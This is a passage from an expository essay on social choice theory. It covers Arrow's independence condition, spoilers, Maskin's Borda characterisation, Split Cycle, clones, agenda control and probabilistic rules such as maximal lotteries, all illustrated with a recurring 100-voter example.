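Under the Borda count, the result between A and B can depend on where voters rank C, which violates independence. It is hard to judge whether independence is a reasonable requirement, because people often defend it with arguments for two other, similar conditions.

### Changed minds, shorter lists and spoilers

Arrow's independence condition keeps the options fixed and varies people's preferences. If nobody changes how they rank x against y, the social comparison of x and y must stay the same. Contraction consistency, discussed earlier with choice functions, keeps the preferences fixed and shortens the list of options. If x wins from the full list, it must still win after some losing options are removed.

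The other condition concerns spoilers, losing candidates whose presence changes which of the others wins. Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, applies this idea to a fixed list of candidates by treating a candidate who doesn't run as one whom every voter ranks last. B is then a spoiler for C if C is above A in the collective ranking when every voter puts B last, but A is above C when some voters move B to the top and change nothing else.

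Suppose 40 people rank A over C over B, and 60 rank C over A over B. C is the obvious winner. Now 35 of the 60 move B to the top, so they rank B over C over A. Plurality gives A 40 votes, B 35 and C 25, so B has spoiled the election for C. Instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places and passes those votes to each voter's next choice, also elects A. It eliminates C, and A then beats B by 65 votes to 35, although 60 people prefer C to A and 65 prefer C to B. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2021) describes a real case, the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont. Majorities preferred Andy Montroll to every other candidate, but instant-runoff voting elected Bob Kiss because a third candidate, Kurt Wright, was a spoiler.

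The Borda count still puts C ahead of A, by 125 points to 105. Moving B from the bottom of a ballot to the top takes one point each from A and C, so it can't change which of them is ahead. But if the 40 move B up one place, so that they rank A over B over C, the ballots are those of the original 100 people, and A leads C by 105 to 85. Nobody has changed their ranking of A against C at any stage. The Borda count is therefore free of spoilers in Maskin's sense, yet it violates Arrow's condition.

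### The dead candidate

Suppose the 100 people vote using the Borda count, the result is B, A, C, and then C dies, like the candidate in Arrow's story. If they cross C out of the result, B wins. If they cross C out of the ballots and count again, A beats B by 65 to 35.

The philosopher Bengt Hansson argued in 1973 that Arrow had confused independence with contraction consistency. In the story, one candidate becomes unavailable, but nobody's preferences change. A group that picks the highest available candidate in a fixed ranking always meets contraction consistency, even if the ranking came from the Borda count. Read this way, the story gives no reason to reject the Borda count.

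Georges Bordes and Nicolaus Tideman defended Arrow against this charge in 1991, and Arrow's wording leaves room for a defence. He wanted to blot the name of the dead candidate, C, out of the ballots, not just out of the result. A recount of those ballots can't reflect what anyone thought of C, so two electorates that disagree only about C must make the same choice between A and B. If the group also has a ranking from before the death, the recount should match it. Holliday and Pacuit prove that, for rules that never produce a cycle, the two always match exactly when the rule satisfies a version of independence that also covers elections with different lists of candidates.

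The story therefore supports independence if one insists that the original ranking must match every possible recount. That is a demanding requirement, because a Borda recount with two candidates left is a majority vote, and no ranking can match all three majorities among the 100 people. The group could give up the ranking and recount whenever a candidate drops out, or keep the ranking and accept that people's opinions of C helped decide between A and B.

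### What independence protects

In the 1963 edition of his book, Arrow added an argument for independence based on what a group can observe. A group can, at least in principle, find out how people rank the available options by offering them choices. It can't learn this way how they rank options that nobody can have, so it shouldn't rely on those rankings. This is a good reason to ignore preferences about impossible options, but a weaker reason to ignore C when C is on the ballot and everyone has already ranked it.

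Independence also removes an easy way to manipulate the result. Among the 100 people, B beats A by 110 Borda points to 105. If six of the 40 people who like A best still truthfully rank A above B but pretend to prefer C to B, B loses six points and A wins by 105 to 104.

In their 2019 defence of independence, the political scientists John Patty and Elizabeth Penn concentrate on changes to a single person's ranking. Any violation of independence can be traced to such a change. If each person ranks x and y the same way in two profiles, but the rule gives different results for the pair, we can turn one profile into the other by changing one person's ranking at a time. At some step the result for x and y must change, even though the person whose ranking changed still ranks x and y the same way. It would be good to rule this out, but by Arrow's theorem a rule that does so completely must give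 up one of the other conditions.

### When fairness depends on a third option

Mackie objected that candidates on the ballot are not irrelevant. The economist Marc Fleurbaey has similarly objected that judging whether a division of goods is fair can require information that independence excludes.

Suppose Ann and Bob are dividing 12 loaves of bread and 12 bottles of wine. Option x gives Ann 8 loaves and 4 bottles, and option y gives her 7 loaves and 3 bottles. Bob gets the rest. If both people always want more of everything, Ann prefers x and Bob prefers y, whatever else we know about their tastes. But their tastes determine whether either of them would rather have the other's share:

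| Value of a loaf to Ann | Value of a loaf to Bob | Who envies the other under x | Who envies the other under y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bottles | Half a bottle | Nobody | Ann |
| 4 bottles | 2 bottles | Bob | Nobody |

Someone who cares about envy would choose x in the first case and y in the second. Independence requires the same social ranking of x and y in both cases, because Ann prefers x and Bob prefers y each time. Whether Ann envies Bob under x depends on how she ranks x against a third option in which they swap shares.

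Fleurbaey's weak independence allows some of this information. The comparison of x and y may also depend on which other shares each person would find exactly as good as those they get under x and y. One rule that meets this condition builds on a 1978 idea by Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler. For each person, it finds the fraction of all the bread and wine that they would consider as good as their own share, then ranks the options by the smaller of the two fractions. In the first case, x is worth 56 per cent of everything to both Ann and Bob, while y is worth 47 per cent to Ann and 64 per cent to Bob, so x ranks higher. In the second case, x is worth 60 per cent to Ann and 44 per cent to Bob, while y is worth 52 per cent to Ann and 53 per cent to Bob, so y ranks higher.

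This rule always gives a ranking, respects unanimous preferences, has no dictator, and uses no information about how happy anybody is. But weak independence doesn't help in an ordinary election. When voters rank candidates without ties, no one considers another candidate exactly as good as x, so there is no extra information to use and Arrow's theorem still applies.

### Counting the options in between

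Maskin objects that independence prevents a rule from considering how strongly people feel. Suppose 45 people rank A over C over B, and 55 rank B over A over C. The Borda count puts A first with 145 points to B's 110. If the 45 instead rank A over B over C, B wins by 155 to 145. Independence forbids this change, but Maskin thinks it makes sense. The 45 probably care more about getting A instead of B when C lies between the two than when C is last.

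The argument needs only the assumption that, before seeing someone's ranking, we have no reason to expect any option to suit them better than another. Suppose A, B and C are worth 10, 6 and 1 to someone, in some order, and they prefer A to B. If C is in the middle, the gap between A and B is 10 − 1 = 9. If C is last, the gap is 10 − 6 = 4, and if C is first, it is 6 − 1 = 5. Whatever the three numbers are, the gap is largest when C is in the middle, so it is also largest on average. Without further assumptions, this is all we can infer from the ranking about strength of preference.

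Maskin therefore weakens Arrow's condition. Society must rank x and y the same way in two profiles if each person ranks them the same way in both and has the same number of other options between them. The Borda count satisfies this condition because the difference between the points that a person gives to x and y depends only on how many places apart they are. Plurality and instant-runoff voting violate it. In the spoiler example, both rules reversed the order of A and C when B moved from the bottom to the top of 35 ballots, even though B was not between A and C in either position.

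Maskin's theorem combines this condition with an unrestricted domain and three of May's conditions for majority rule, extended to more than two options: treating people alike, treating options alike and positive responsiveness. It adds two more:

- The rule is consistent between groups. If several separate groups would each get the same social ranking, without ties, the option at the top also comes first when the groups combine.
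- It is continuous. If society strictly prefers x to y, a small enough change in the share of people holding each ranking doesn't alter this.

For a population so large that any share of it can hold any ranking, the Borda count is the only rule that meets all these conditions and always gives a ranking. The theorem assumes that individual rankings have no ties.

We can see how the proof works by treating the 100 people as percentages of a large population.

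1. Suppose exactly a third of the population has each of the three rankings. Then A and B must tie. If A were above B, treating people and options alike would also put B above C and C above A, which is a cycle. The same goes if B were above A.
2. People who rank A over B over C and people who rank C over A over B both have A directly above B. Moving people between these two groups therefore makes no difference to the comparison of A and B. They tie whenever exactly a third of people rank B over C over A.
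3. By positive responsiveness, B is above A if more than a third of people rank B over C over A, and A is above B if fewer do.

In the example, B must be above A because 35 per cent rank B over C over A. A must be above C because 40 per cent rank A over B over C, and B must be above C because only 25 per cent rank C over A over B. This gives B, A, C, which is the Borda order. For other profiles, Maskin splits the population into symmetrical parts like the one in step 1, then uses consistency and continuity to recombine them.

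If people could hold only these three rankings, the Borda count would satisfy even Arrow's original condition, because knowing that someone prefers A to B would tell us that they rank nothing between the two.

With exactly three options, consistency between groups is essential to singling out the Borda count. In *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, Gendler (2024) constructed other rules that treat all people alike and all options alike, reward extra support and meet Maskin's condition, for infinite electorates and for large finite ones. Maskin describes one of these rules, which meets every condition except consistency between groups. Suppose 30 people rank A two places above B, 10 rank A one place above B, 50 rank B one place above A, and 10 rank B two places above A. The Borda count ties A and B, but Gendler's rule puts A ahead.

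A fourth option removes this freedom. *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (Gendler, 2025) proves that if a finite electorate has four or more options, only three rules always give a ranking, accept every profile of strict rankings, treat all people equally and all options equally, and meet Maskin's condition. They are the Borda count, the Borda count in reverse, and the rule that declares everything tied. Adding weak Pareto leaves only the Borda count, and this also holds for infinite electorates. *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends Maskin's own theorem to finite electorates by replacing continuity with a requirement that the rule not be overly sensitive to small changes in people's preferences.

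Someone who accepts Maskin's condition and wants a full ranking therefore has little choice but to use the Borda count. They must accept its results, including A's victory in the example above, where 55 of the 100 people ranked B first. They must also accept that, as Maskin notes, one person who ranks x two places above y exactly cancels out two people who rank y one place above x. Arrow had excluded such comparisons between people, and the Borda count makes them even though voters never report how strongly they feel. The evidence about strength also depends on who chose the list of options, since adding near-copies of C would widen the gap between A and B for everyone who ranks C between them.

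### Suspending a comparison without reversing it

In 1987 the economist Nick Baigent proposed another way to weaken independence. If society strictly prefers x to y in one profile, then in any other profile where each person ranks x and y as before, society may be indifferent between them but may not prefer y to x. The Borda count fails even this test, because moving C in voters' rankings can turn a win for B over A into a win for A over B.

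Baigent's condition doesn't help much if the group still wants a full ranking. With four or more options, any rule that always gives a ranking and meets weak Pareto and Baigent's condition gives some member a veto. Whenever that person prefers x to y, society must rank x at least as high as y. Relaxing only the ranking requirement also leads to vetoes, as the results on acyclic preferences showed, so Holliday and Kelley relax both independence and the ranking requirement.

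In the advantage-standard model, the advantage of x over y depends only on how people rank x against y. It could be the majority margin, which is the number of people who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. The standard is the advantage that x needs in order to defeat y, and it can depend on everything else in the profile. Society prefers x to y exactly when the advantage exceeds the standard. Since the standard is never below zero, and y's advantage over x is the negative of x's over y, x and y can't both defeat each other. Any rule that meets Arrow's independence condition fits the model with a standard that never changes.

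Holliday and Kelley use an example to argue that the standard should change. Suppose two people rank A over B over C and a third ranks B over A over C. A can reasonably be said to defeat B, by two votes to one. Now suppose the first two people instead rank A over B over C and C over A over B, while the third ranks B over C over A. The same people are on each side of the vote between A and B, but the three options now form a symmetrical cycle. If A defeated B, then B would have to defeat C and C would have to defeat A. A rule that treats all people equally, treats all options equally and avoids cycles therefore can't let any option defeat another here.

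### Split Cycle and Ranked Pairs

Split Cycle is a voting method that fits this model, with the majority margin as the advantage. To find the standard for x to defeat y, we look for chains of majorities that lead from y back to x. Each chain is only as strong as its smallest margin, and the standard is the strength of the strongest chain, or zero if there is none. For the 100 people, this gives:

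| Majority | Advantage | Chain leading back | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B over C | 50 | C over A by 20, A over B by 30 | 20 | B defeats C |
| A over B | 30 | B over C by 50, C over A by 20 | 20 | A defeats B |
| C over A | 20 | A over B by 30, B over C by 50 | 30 | No defeat |

C's majority over A falls short of the standard, so A is undefeated and wins. We get the same result by first finding the majorities with the smallest margin in each majority cycle, then discarding them all.

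If all 100 people moved B to the bottom of their rankings, no chain would lead from A to C. The standard for C to defeat A would fall to zero, so C's margin of 20 would be enough. This violates Arrow's independence, because nobody would have changed how they rank A against C. But the result would only change from no defeat to a defeat of A by C. Split Cycle can never have A defeat C while a majority prefers C to A.

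Holliday and Pacuit turned this idea into a condition called Coherent IIA. If x defeats y in one election, x must also defeat y in any other election where each voter ranks the two as in the first, unless the second election has new or stronger majority cycles involving x and y. They combine this with five conditions that many voting methods meet, and prove that among the rules that meet all six, Split Cycle declares the most defeats.

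Ranked Pairs, which Tideman proposed in 1987, goes through the majorities from largest to smallest and keeps each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already kept. For the 100 people, it keeps B over C and A over B but skips C over A, so A wins again.

Tideman filled in the missing comparison to get the ranking A, B, C, but Holliday and Kelley leave A and C unranked. To see why, suppose the 35 people who rank B over C over A move C to the top. C now beats both A and B by 60 votes to 40, so Ranked Pairs puts C above A. If the original result had put A above C, the group's ranking of the two would have reversed even though nobody changed how they rank A against C. A group that wants a full ranking from Ranked Pairs has to accept such reversals.

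With four options, Ranked Pairs can be more decisive than Split Cycle. Suppose a majority is the smallest in its cycle, but Ranked Pairs has already broken that cycle by skipping a larger majority that also belongs to another cycle. Ranked Pairs then keeps the smaller majority, while Split Cycle discards both majorities. In one of Holliday and Kelley's examples, Split Cycle leaves two candidates undefeated and Ranked Pairs leaves only one.

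One advantage of Split Cycle over Ranked Pairs is that an undefeated candidate x stays undefeated when a new voter ranks x first. The new ballot lowers any rival y's margin over x by one and lowers the standard y must meet to defeat x by at most one, so y still can't defeat x. Under Ranked Pairs, a single ballot can change the standard by more than one, and a new supporter can cause x to lose.

Neither method guarantees path independence. A group that needs it can use a stricter test called covering. Under this test, x defeats y only if a majority prefers x to y and every option that beats x in a majority vote also beats y. Strict social preferences are then transitive and nobody has a veto. But C beats A and doesn't beat B, so A no longer defeats B, and similar reasoning applies to the other two pairs. All three options are left undefeated, so the group of 100 still needs another way to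 choose.

### Violations on real ballots

Sana, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms*, measured how badly five voting rules violate independence, using ballots from 1,070 Scottish local elections. As in Arrow's story of the dead candidate, they remove one candidate from the ballots and apply the rule again. They then count the pairs of remaining candidates whose order has changed. They do this for each candidate, divide the total by the largest possible total, and subtract the result from 1. A score of 1 means that removing any one candidate never changes the order of the others.

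For the 100 people, the Borda count scores only a third. It ranks the options B, A, C, but A beats B without C, and C beats A without B. Plurality scores two-thirds because it ranks them A, B, C, and the order of the remaining two changes only when B is removed.

On the Scottish ballots, the Borda count most often had the highest score of the five. The 2022 election in Renfrewshire Ward 2 had five candidates, so each rule faced five removals with six remaining pairs each time, or 30 comparisons:

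| Rule | Score | Reversals out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | 0.93 | 2 |
| One point for each of a voter's top two | 0.93 | 2 |
| One point for each of a voter's top three | 0.90 | 3 |
| Plurality | 0.80 | 6 |
| Single transferable vote | 0.73 | 8 |

The single transferable vote, which Scotland uses for these elections, works like instant-runoff voting but fills several seats. It scored low partly because it isn't designed to produce a full ranking, so Sana and colleagues had to construct one from the order in which candidates were elected and eliminated. Scottish voters also often rank only as many candidates as there are seats, so their ballots give little information about the others.

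In Renfrewshire, all five rules put first the candidate whom majorities preferred to each of the others, but they disagreed about the rest. Plurality and the single transferable vote each ranked some candidate above another when only about 31 per cent of voters agreed, counting each voter who ranked neither as half. The Borda count's ranking contradicted no majority. Sana and colleagues don't treat stability as a measure of fairness, because council elections may also need to respond to changes in opinion and give sizeable minorities some of the seats.

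## Choosing once from a fixed list of options

How a rule behaves when an option is removed matters only if options can be removed. A jury that awards one prize from a published shortlist chooses once, from a list settled before anyone votes. Denicolò (1989), in *Fixed Agenda Social Choice Theory*, describes Arrow's broader problem as finding a rule that selects one or more options from every non-empty subset of the full list. Ten options have 1,023 such subsets, and a group that chooses once faces only one of them. According to Maskin, Arrow saw the social ranking as a contingency plan in case the top choice proves impossible.

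### What is left of independence

Arrow originally stated independence in terms of menus, the sets of options open to choice. This version, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, applies to every menu drawn from the full list. If each person ranks the options on a menu the same way in two profiles, the group must make the same choice from that menu in both.

Suppose the group only ever chooses from the full list of options. Two sets of ballots that rank all the options the same way are identical, so the independence condition requires only that a rule give the same result for the same ballots. The Borda count, plurality, instant-runoff voting and many other rules meet it. In the group of 100 (40 rank A over B over C, 35 rank B over C over A, and 25 rank C over A over B), the Borda count elects B, and the group never has to choose between A and B alone.

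Two of Arrow's arguments for independence don't apply when a group chooses once from a fixed list. The example of the dead candidate depends on a candidate leaving the list, and the argument about what a group can observe concerns unavailable options. Manipulation is still a concern. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s that under any rule that always picks one winner, allows at least three options to win and has no dictator, a voter can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their ranking.

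### Fixed and variable menus

Holliday and Pacuit distinguish two versions of the condition on pairs. Fixed-menu independence, the usual version, applies to profiles over the same list of options. Variable-menu independence also applies when the lists differ, as long as both include the two options being compared.

The difference affects how far a dictator's power reaches. Suppose a group takes a majority vote when there are two options and copies Ann's ranking when there are more. This rule meets fixed-menu independence, because Ann's power over longer lists doesn't affect the vote on two options. It fails variable-menu independence, because adding a third option at the bottom of everyone's ballot lets Ann decide between the first two. To meet that condition, she would have to decide between them without the third option as well. Variable-menu independence therefore rules out majority voting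 even on two options, if the rule must also rank longer lists and respect unanimous preferences.

Vetoes carry over from longer lists to shorter ones in the same way. Blau and Deb's theorem, which guarantees that someone has a veto, applies only when there are at least as many options as people. But under variable-menu independence, 100 people choosing among three options are still subject to it, because the rule must also give consistent results on a list of 100 options.

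Georges Bordes and Nicolaus Tideman, who defended Arrow's story of the dead candidate, suggested a reading on which the menu varies. In Holliday and Pacuit's description, the full list contains everyone who could possibly stand for office, perhaps millions of people, and the menu is the few on the ballot. Arrow's condition on menus is then easy to meet, since ballots record no opinions about anyone else. The difficulty comes from also requiring one ranking of all the potential candidates to explain the winner on every possible ballot. Together, these demands amount to variable-menu independence. Holliday and Pacuit object that a voting method can use only the ballots, not people's private preferences about candidates who aren't on them. A town that only needs to elect a mayor has little reason to want a ranking of everyone who might have stood.

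### Denicolò's results for a single menu

The impossibility returns if we restate independence for a group that faces only one menu. Duddy and Piggins (2020), in *A Foundation for Pareto Optimality*, explain the restated conditions in terms of blocking. Option y blocks option x if x loses in every profile where each person ranks x against y as they do in the current profile.

Denicolò's independence condition says that if a rule chooses x and rejects y, it must still reject y whenever everyone ranks x and y the same way as before, even if their other rankings change. He proved in 1985 that, with three or more options and an unrestricted domain, a rule that meets this condition and never chooses an option when everyone prefers another must have a dictator. If the dictator prefers x to y, the rule never chooses y.

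A weaker condition applies only when there is a single winner, which must then block all the other options. Denicolò showed that this condition leads to an oligarchy. An option loses if every oligarch prefers some other option to it, and it can't be the sole winner if even one oligarch does. If the rule also treats people alike, everyone is an oligarch, so an option can be the sole winner only if nobody prefers another option.

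Campbell and Kelly (1996), in *Independent Social Choice Correspondences*, reached a similar conclusion from a version of independence for a fixed menu. They showed that either exactly two options can ever be chosen or at most one person's preferences have any effect, even if the rule gives no result for smaller menus.

All these results need a condition that links different profiles, and there is good reason to reject Denicolò's. Suppose a rule chooses only A from the rankings of the 100 people. Under even his weaker condition, C still can't be chosen as long as nobody changes how they rank A against C. So if everyone moves B to the bottom of their ranking, C still can't be chosen, although 60 people prefer it to A and the only other option is everyone's last choice. In the original rankings, C had a majority over A and lost to B by 75 votes to 25, so it is odd to blame A for C's loss. A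 rule that chose B or C from those rankings would have the same problem, because 65 people prefer A to B and 75 prefer B to C.

The group can avoid this by choosing all three options, but then it still has to pick one. Duddy and Piggins study a condition of intermediate strength, under which each rejected option must be blocked by at least one chosen option. Only one rule meets this condition, treats people alike and satisfies two conditions about pairs on which nobody disagrees. It chooses every option that can't be replaced without making someone worse off. A more decisive rule for a fixed list has to let third options affect the result.

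### Control over the menu

Someone still has to write the list, and that person may be able to decide the result. Holliday and Pacuit prove that no rule can both follow the majority whenever there are two options and always keep its winner when losing options leave the list. The 100 people show why:

| Winner from A, B and C | Option removed | Winner of the remaining vote |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | C, by 60 to 40 |
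| B | C | A, by 65 to 35 |
| C | A | B, by 75 to 25 |

Whatever rule the group uses for three options, removing one loser before the vote is enough to defeat the winner.

Candidates can do this themselves by withdrawing. If C is a politician who prefers A to B, C can leave the race and turn a Borda victory for B into a majority victory for A. In 2001 Bhaskar Dutta, Matthew Jackson and Michel Le Breton showed that under every voting procedure that respects unanimity and has no dictator, candidates who don't win can sometimes get a result they prefer by entering or leaving the race.

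Adding an option can change the winner even without a cycle. Suppose three people prefer A to B and two prefer B to A, so A wins. Now someone adds B2, a near-copy of B that everyone ranks just below B. The three rank A over B over B2, and the two rank B over B2 over A. The Borda scores are:

- A: 3 × 2 = 6
- B: 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7
- B2: 2 × 1 = 2

B wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. The copy adds a point to B's score on all five ballots but to A's score on only three.

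A small minority can win this way if it adds enough copies. Suppose all voters rank the versions of A together and the versions of B together, and order the versions within each group the same way. The top-ranked version of A beats the top-ranked version of B exactly when the number of A's supporters times the number of versions of A exceeds the same product for B. Ten people can therefore defeat 90 by entering ten versions of B against a single A, since 10 × 10 is more than 90 × 1. The 90 can win again by entering a second version of A.

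### Independence of clones

Options are clones if nobody ranks any other option between them or level with them. Tideman introduced the independence of clones condition. Under this condition, adding or removing a clone may change which clone wins, but it must not change whether a clone wins or, if none does, which other option wins.

| Rule | Independent of clones? | What happens when someone adds a clone |
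|---|---|---|
| Borda count | No | It can give extra points to the option it copies |
| Plurality | No | It can split the first places of the option it copies |
| Most head-to-head wins | No | It gives an extra win to any option that beats it |
| Instant-runoff voting | Yes | If it goes out, its votes pass to the other clones |
| Ranked Pairs | Yes, with a suitable tie-breaking rule | It has the same margins against outside options |
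| Split Cycle | Yes | It has the same margins against outside options |

*Complete Independence of Clones in the Ranked Pairs Rule* (Zavist and Tideman, 1989) introduced the tie-breaking rule for Ranked Pairs. Without that rule, clones can still affect the result in a few cases.

Under plurality, adding a copy of an option hurts that option. If 60 of 100 voters prefer A to B and a copy of A takes half of their votes, B wins with 40 votes to 30 for each version of A. A group can therefore help its favourite by adding copies of it under the Borda count, or copies of its rival under plurality.

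Clones also matter when an earlier election chooses the options, as in the "Final Four" elections that Alaska has held, where four candidates advance to the general election. Holliday (2025), in *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method*, proposes electing the finalist with the most head-to-head wins and breaking ties in favour of the one with the smallest head-to-head loss. Among the 100 people, each option has one win, and A is elected because its only loss, by 20 votes, is the smallest. If a clone of C also reaches the final and everyone ranks it just below C, B beats both versions of C, and C beats A and its own clone, so B and C have two wins each. B is then elected because its only loss is by 30 votes and C's is by 50. The method is simple to explain to voters, but it gives parties a reason to influence which similar candidates reach the final.

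Split Cycle also offers some protection against new options that aren't clones. Holliday and Pacuit show that an undefeated option stays undefeated unless a majority prefers the new option to it. The new option may still be undefeated as well and win a tie-break. Removing an option can still change the winner. In the example with 100 people, A is the only undefeated option, but C wins if B is removed.

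### The order of votes

When a group votes on two options at a time, whoever sets the order can control the result without changing the list of options. With three options in a cycle, if people vote for what they prefer, that person can make their favoured option win by keeping it out of the first vote.

With more options, suppose we can arrange them in a line so that a majority prefers each one to the next. We can make the first option win by starting with a vote between the last two, then working back up the line and putting each earlier option against the current winner. The first option enters last, so it needs to win only one vote, while an option in the opening vote would have to win every vote.

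This can produce a winner that everyone thinks is worse than another option. In the earlier example where B1 and B2 replaced B, with B1 just above B2 on all 100 ballots, the votes could go as follows:

1. A beats B1 by 65 votes to 35.
2. C beats A by 60 votes to 40.
3. B2 beats C by 75 votes to 25.

B2 wins, although all 100 people prefer B1.

Even if voters know the order and one another's preferences and vote strategically, whoever sets the order can still choose which of the three options wins. Suppose the original group votes on A against B, and the winner then faces C. Everyone knows that A would lose to C and B would beat C, so the first vote is really a choice between C and B. The 40 people who like A best prefer B to C, so they vote for B, which wins. If the first vote is B against C instead, C wins by the same reasoning, and if it is A against C, A wins.

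If people vote for what they prefer, an option that beats every other head to head wins in any order, so the person who sets the order can change the winner only when no such option exists. Holliday knows of only two elections without one among more than 300 single-winner US elections with ranked ballots and at least three candidates. Cycles may be more common when the person who sets the order also writes the proposals, since they can look for ones that produce a cycle.

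### Checks for the designer

The designer should first find out who can propose options and who can remove them. Letting any group above a modest size add an option makes it harder for one faction to keep a rival off the list, but it also makes it easier to add copies of existing options. To test how much the list affects the result, the designer can take ballots from earlier decisions, delete each option in turn and recount. If the winner often changes, factions have reason to compete for control of the list.

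The list should close before anyone sees the ballots, and preferably before reliable polls appear, because late changes are easiest to exploit when people can predict their effect. If an option might drop out after the vote, the rules should specify whether to remove it from the result or recount the ballots without it, because the two methods can produce different winners. A group that votes on options in pairs can draw the order of the votes by lot after the list closes, or collect full rankings so that no order is needed.

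Exact duplicates are easy to merge before the vote. Near-copies, such as similar responses from an AI system, require a judgment about whether the differences matter to anyone. Ballots provide some evidence, because every voter ranks clones next to each other. But if even one voter ranks another option between two near-copies, they aren't clones. A designer who plans to merge options after the vote should decide in advance what share of ballots must rank them next to each other. In the five-person vote, counting B2 as a separate option changes the Borda winner from A to B.

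## Choosing by lottery

A rule can give each option a probability and choose one by lottery, instead of naming a winner or ranking the options. Arrow's conditions still make sense for such a rule, but as restrictions on the probabilities.

### Random dictatorship

The simplest rule of this kind is to draw one ballot at random and choose that person's favourite. In the example, A has a 40 per cent chance of winning, B 35 per cent and C 25 per cent. The rule is called random dictatorship, although before the draw each person has an equal 1 in 100 chance of deciding the outcome.

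Like plurality, random dictatorship never chooses an option if there is another that everyone prefers. It also meets a version of independence. If only A and B are available, A wins with 65 per cent probability, whatever people think of C. Nobody has a reason to misreport their preferences, because a ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then its first choice wins. Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that, when rankings contain no ties, random dictatorship is the only rule that treats people alike, never chooses an option if there is another that everyone prefers, and never rewards misreporting, however strongly people prefer some options to others (Brandt 2017, *Rolling the Dice*).

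Ties in people's rankings make this harder. The usual remedy is to put the people in a random order and let each in turn narrow the list to their favourites among the options left. A theorem from 2016, found with a computer's help, shows that when ties are allowed and there are at least four people and four options, every rule that treats all people alike and all options alike has at least one of two failures. It sometimes chooses a lottery that another lottery would improve on for somebody at nobody's expense, or it sometimes lets a person gain by misreporting their ranking. Either failure holds whatever utilities lie behind the rankings.

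Many people object to how much random dictatorship leaves to chance. If 99 people prefer x to y and one prefers y, y still wins one time in 100. The rule also ignores everything below first place. If 50 people rank A first, 50 rank C first and everyone thinks B is nearly as good as their favourite, B can never win. Even with two options, the average person does worse than under majority rule. In Brandt's example, two of three people prefer a to b. Under majority rule, two-thirds of them get what they want. Under random dictatorship, the two have a 2/3 chance of getting their way and the third has a 1/3 chance, for an average of 5/9.

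But the third person would never get anything under majority rule. In *Randomized collective choices based on a fractional tournament*, Sprumont (2025) defends lotteries as a way to reflect the diversity of opinion and avoid such a tyranny of the majority.

### Arrow's theorem for probabilities

In 1978 Salvador Barberà and Hugo Sonnenschein studied rules that draw a whole social ranking at random. They required the chance that x ranks above y to depend only on how people rank those two options, and to be 100 per cent when everyone prefers x. Each group then has a definite amount of power, the chance that society adopts the group's shared preference on a pair when everyone else disagrees.

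In any ranking without ties, at most two of the statements "A is above B", "B is above C" and "C is above A" are true, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 200 per cent. For the 100 people, pairwise majority would make all three certain, for a total of 300 per cent. Random dictatorship gives them probabilities of 65, 75 and 60 per cent, which add up to 200 because each person agrees with exactly two of the statements. A rule can therefore give one of these majorities more power than its share of the population only by giving another majority less than its share.

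Andrew McLennan showed in 1980 that, with enough options, a group's power is the sum of its members' individual powers. Sprumont summarises this work as showing that independence and respect for unanimity essentially characterise random dictatorship, in which some people's ballots may be more likely to be drawn than others'.

Peleg and Pattanaik (1986), in *Distribution of Power under Stochastic Social Choice Rules*, reached a similar result for rules that give probabilities for the options on each menu instead of a social ranking. They kept independence, ruled out choosing an option when everyone prefers another, and added regularity, which means that adding options to a menu can't raise the probability of one already there. Weighted random dictatorship almost completely describes how power is distributed under these rules. *Distribution of Coalitional Power in Randomized Multi-Valued Social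 Choice* found that, with at least four options, groups' powers are still additive when the rule may draw several tied options at once.

Lotteries improve on Arrow's result because they let a group share power equally. But under these conditions, each person's share is a chance to be dictator, so a majority of 99 can't be sure of winning.

### The best mixed strategy

Maximal lotteries give majorities more power and violate regularity. Their definition uses a game in which Ann and Bob each secretly name an option. If a majority prefers Ann's option to Bob's, Bob pays Ann one dollar for each vote in the margin. If a majority prefers Bob's, Ann pays him by the same rule.

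With the 100 people's rankings, the margins are 30 for A over B, 50 for B over C, and 20 for C over A. If Ann always names A, Bob can name C and win $20 each time. Any other fixed choice has the same weakness, so Ann should choose at random. To avoid losing on average, she can look for probabilities a, b and c that make her average payment zero against each option:

- Against A, she loses 30 with B and wins 20 with C, so 30b = 20c.
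- Against B, she wins 30 with A and loses 50 with C, so 30a = 50c.
- Against C, she loses 20 with A and wins 50 with B, so 20a = 50b.

The probabilities must also add up to 1, which gives a = 0.5, b = 0.2 and c = 0.3. We can check the result by working out Ann's average winnings:

| Ann names | How often | If Bob names A | If Bob names B | If Bob names C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 | +30 | −20 |
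| B | 20% | −30 | 0 | +50 |
| C | 30% | +20 | −50 | 0 |
| Average | | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No option beats the mixture. No other mixture of options does either, because its result against Ann's would be an average of these zeros.

A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities whose expected majority margin against any option or other lottery is never negative. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that at least one exists for every profile, and a computer can find one quickly. If the number of people is odd and their rankings have no ties, there is exactly one. Germain Kreweras proposed the idea in 1965, and Peter Fishburn rediscovered it and studied it in detail in 1984.

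### Properties of maximal lotteries

If one option beats every other head to head, it wins with certainty. The lottery matters only when no such option exists, which is rare in political elections. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) cites simulations with 15 voters whose preferences followed a spatial model common in political science. Some option beat all the others in 98 per cent of cases with three options and in 59 per cent with 50. With up to 30 options, the lottery gave an average of fewer than four a chance of winning.

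Adding a copy of an option doesn't change the other options' chances. If someone adds C2, which everyone ranks just below C, the probabilities remain 50 per cent for A, 20 for B and 30 for C. C2 gets nothing, because an option that everyone ranks below another is never chosen. If people disagreed about which of C and C2 was better, the two would divide the 30 per cent in the proportions they would get if they were the only options.

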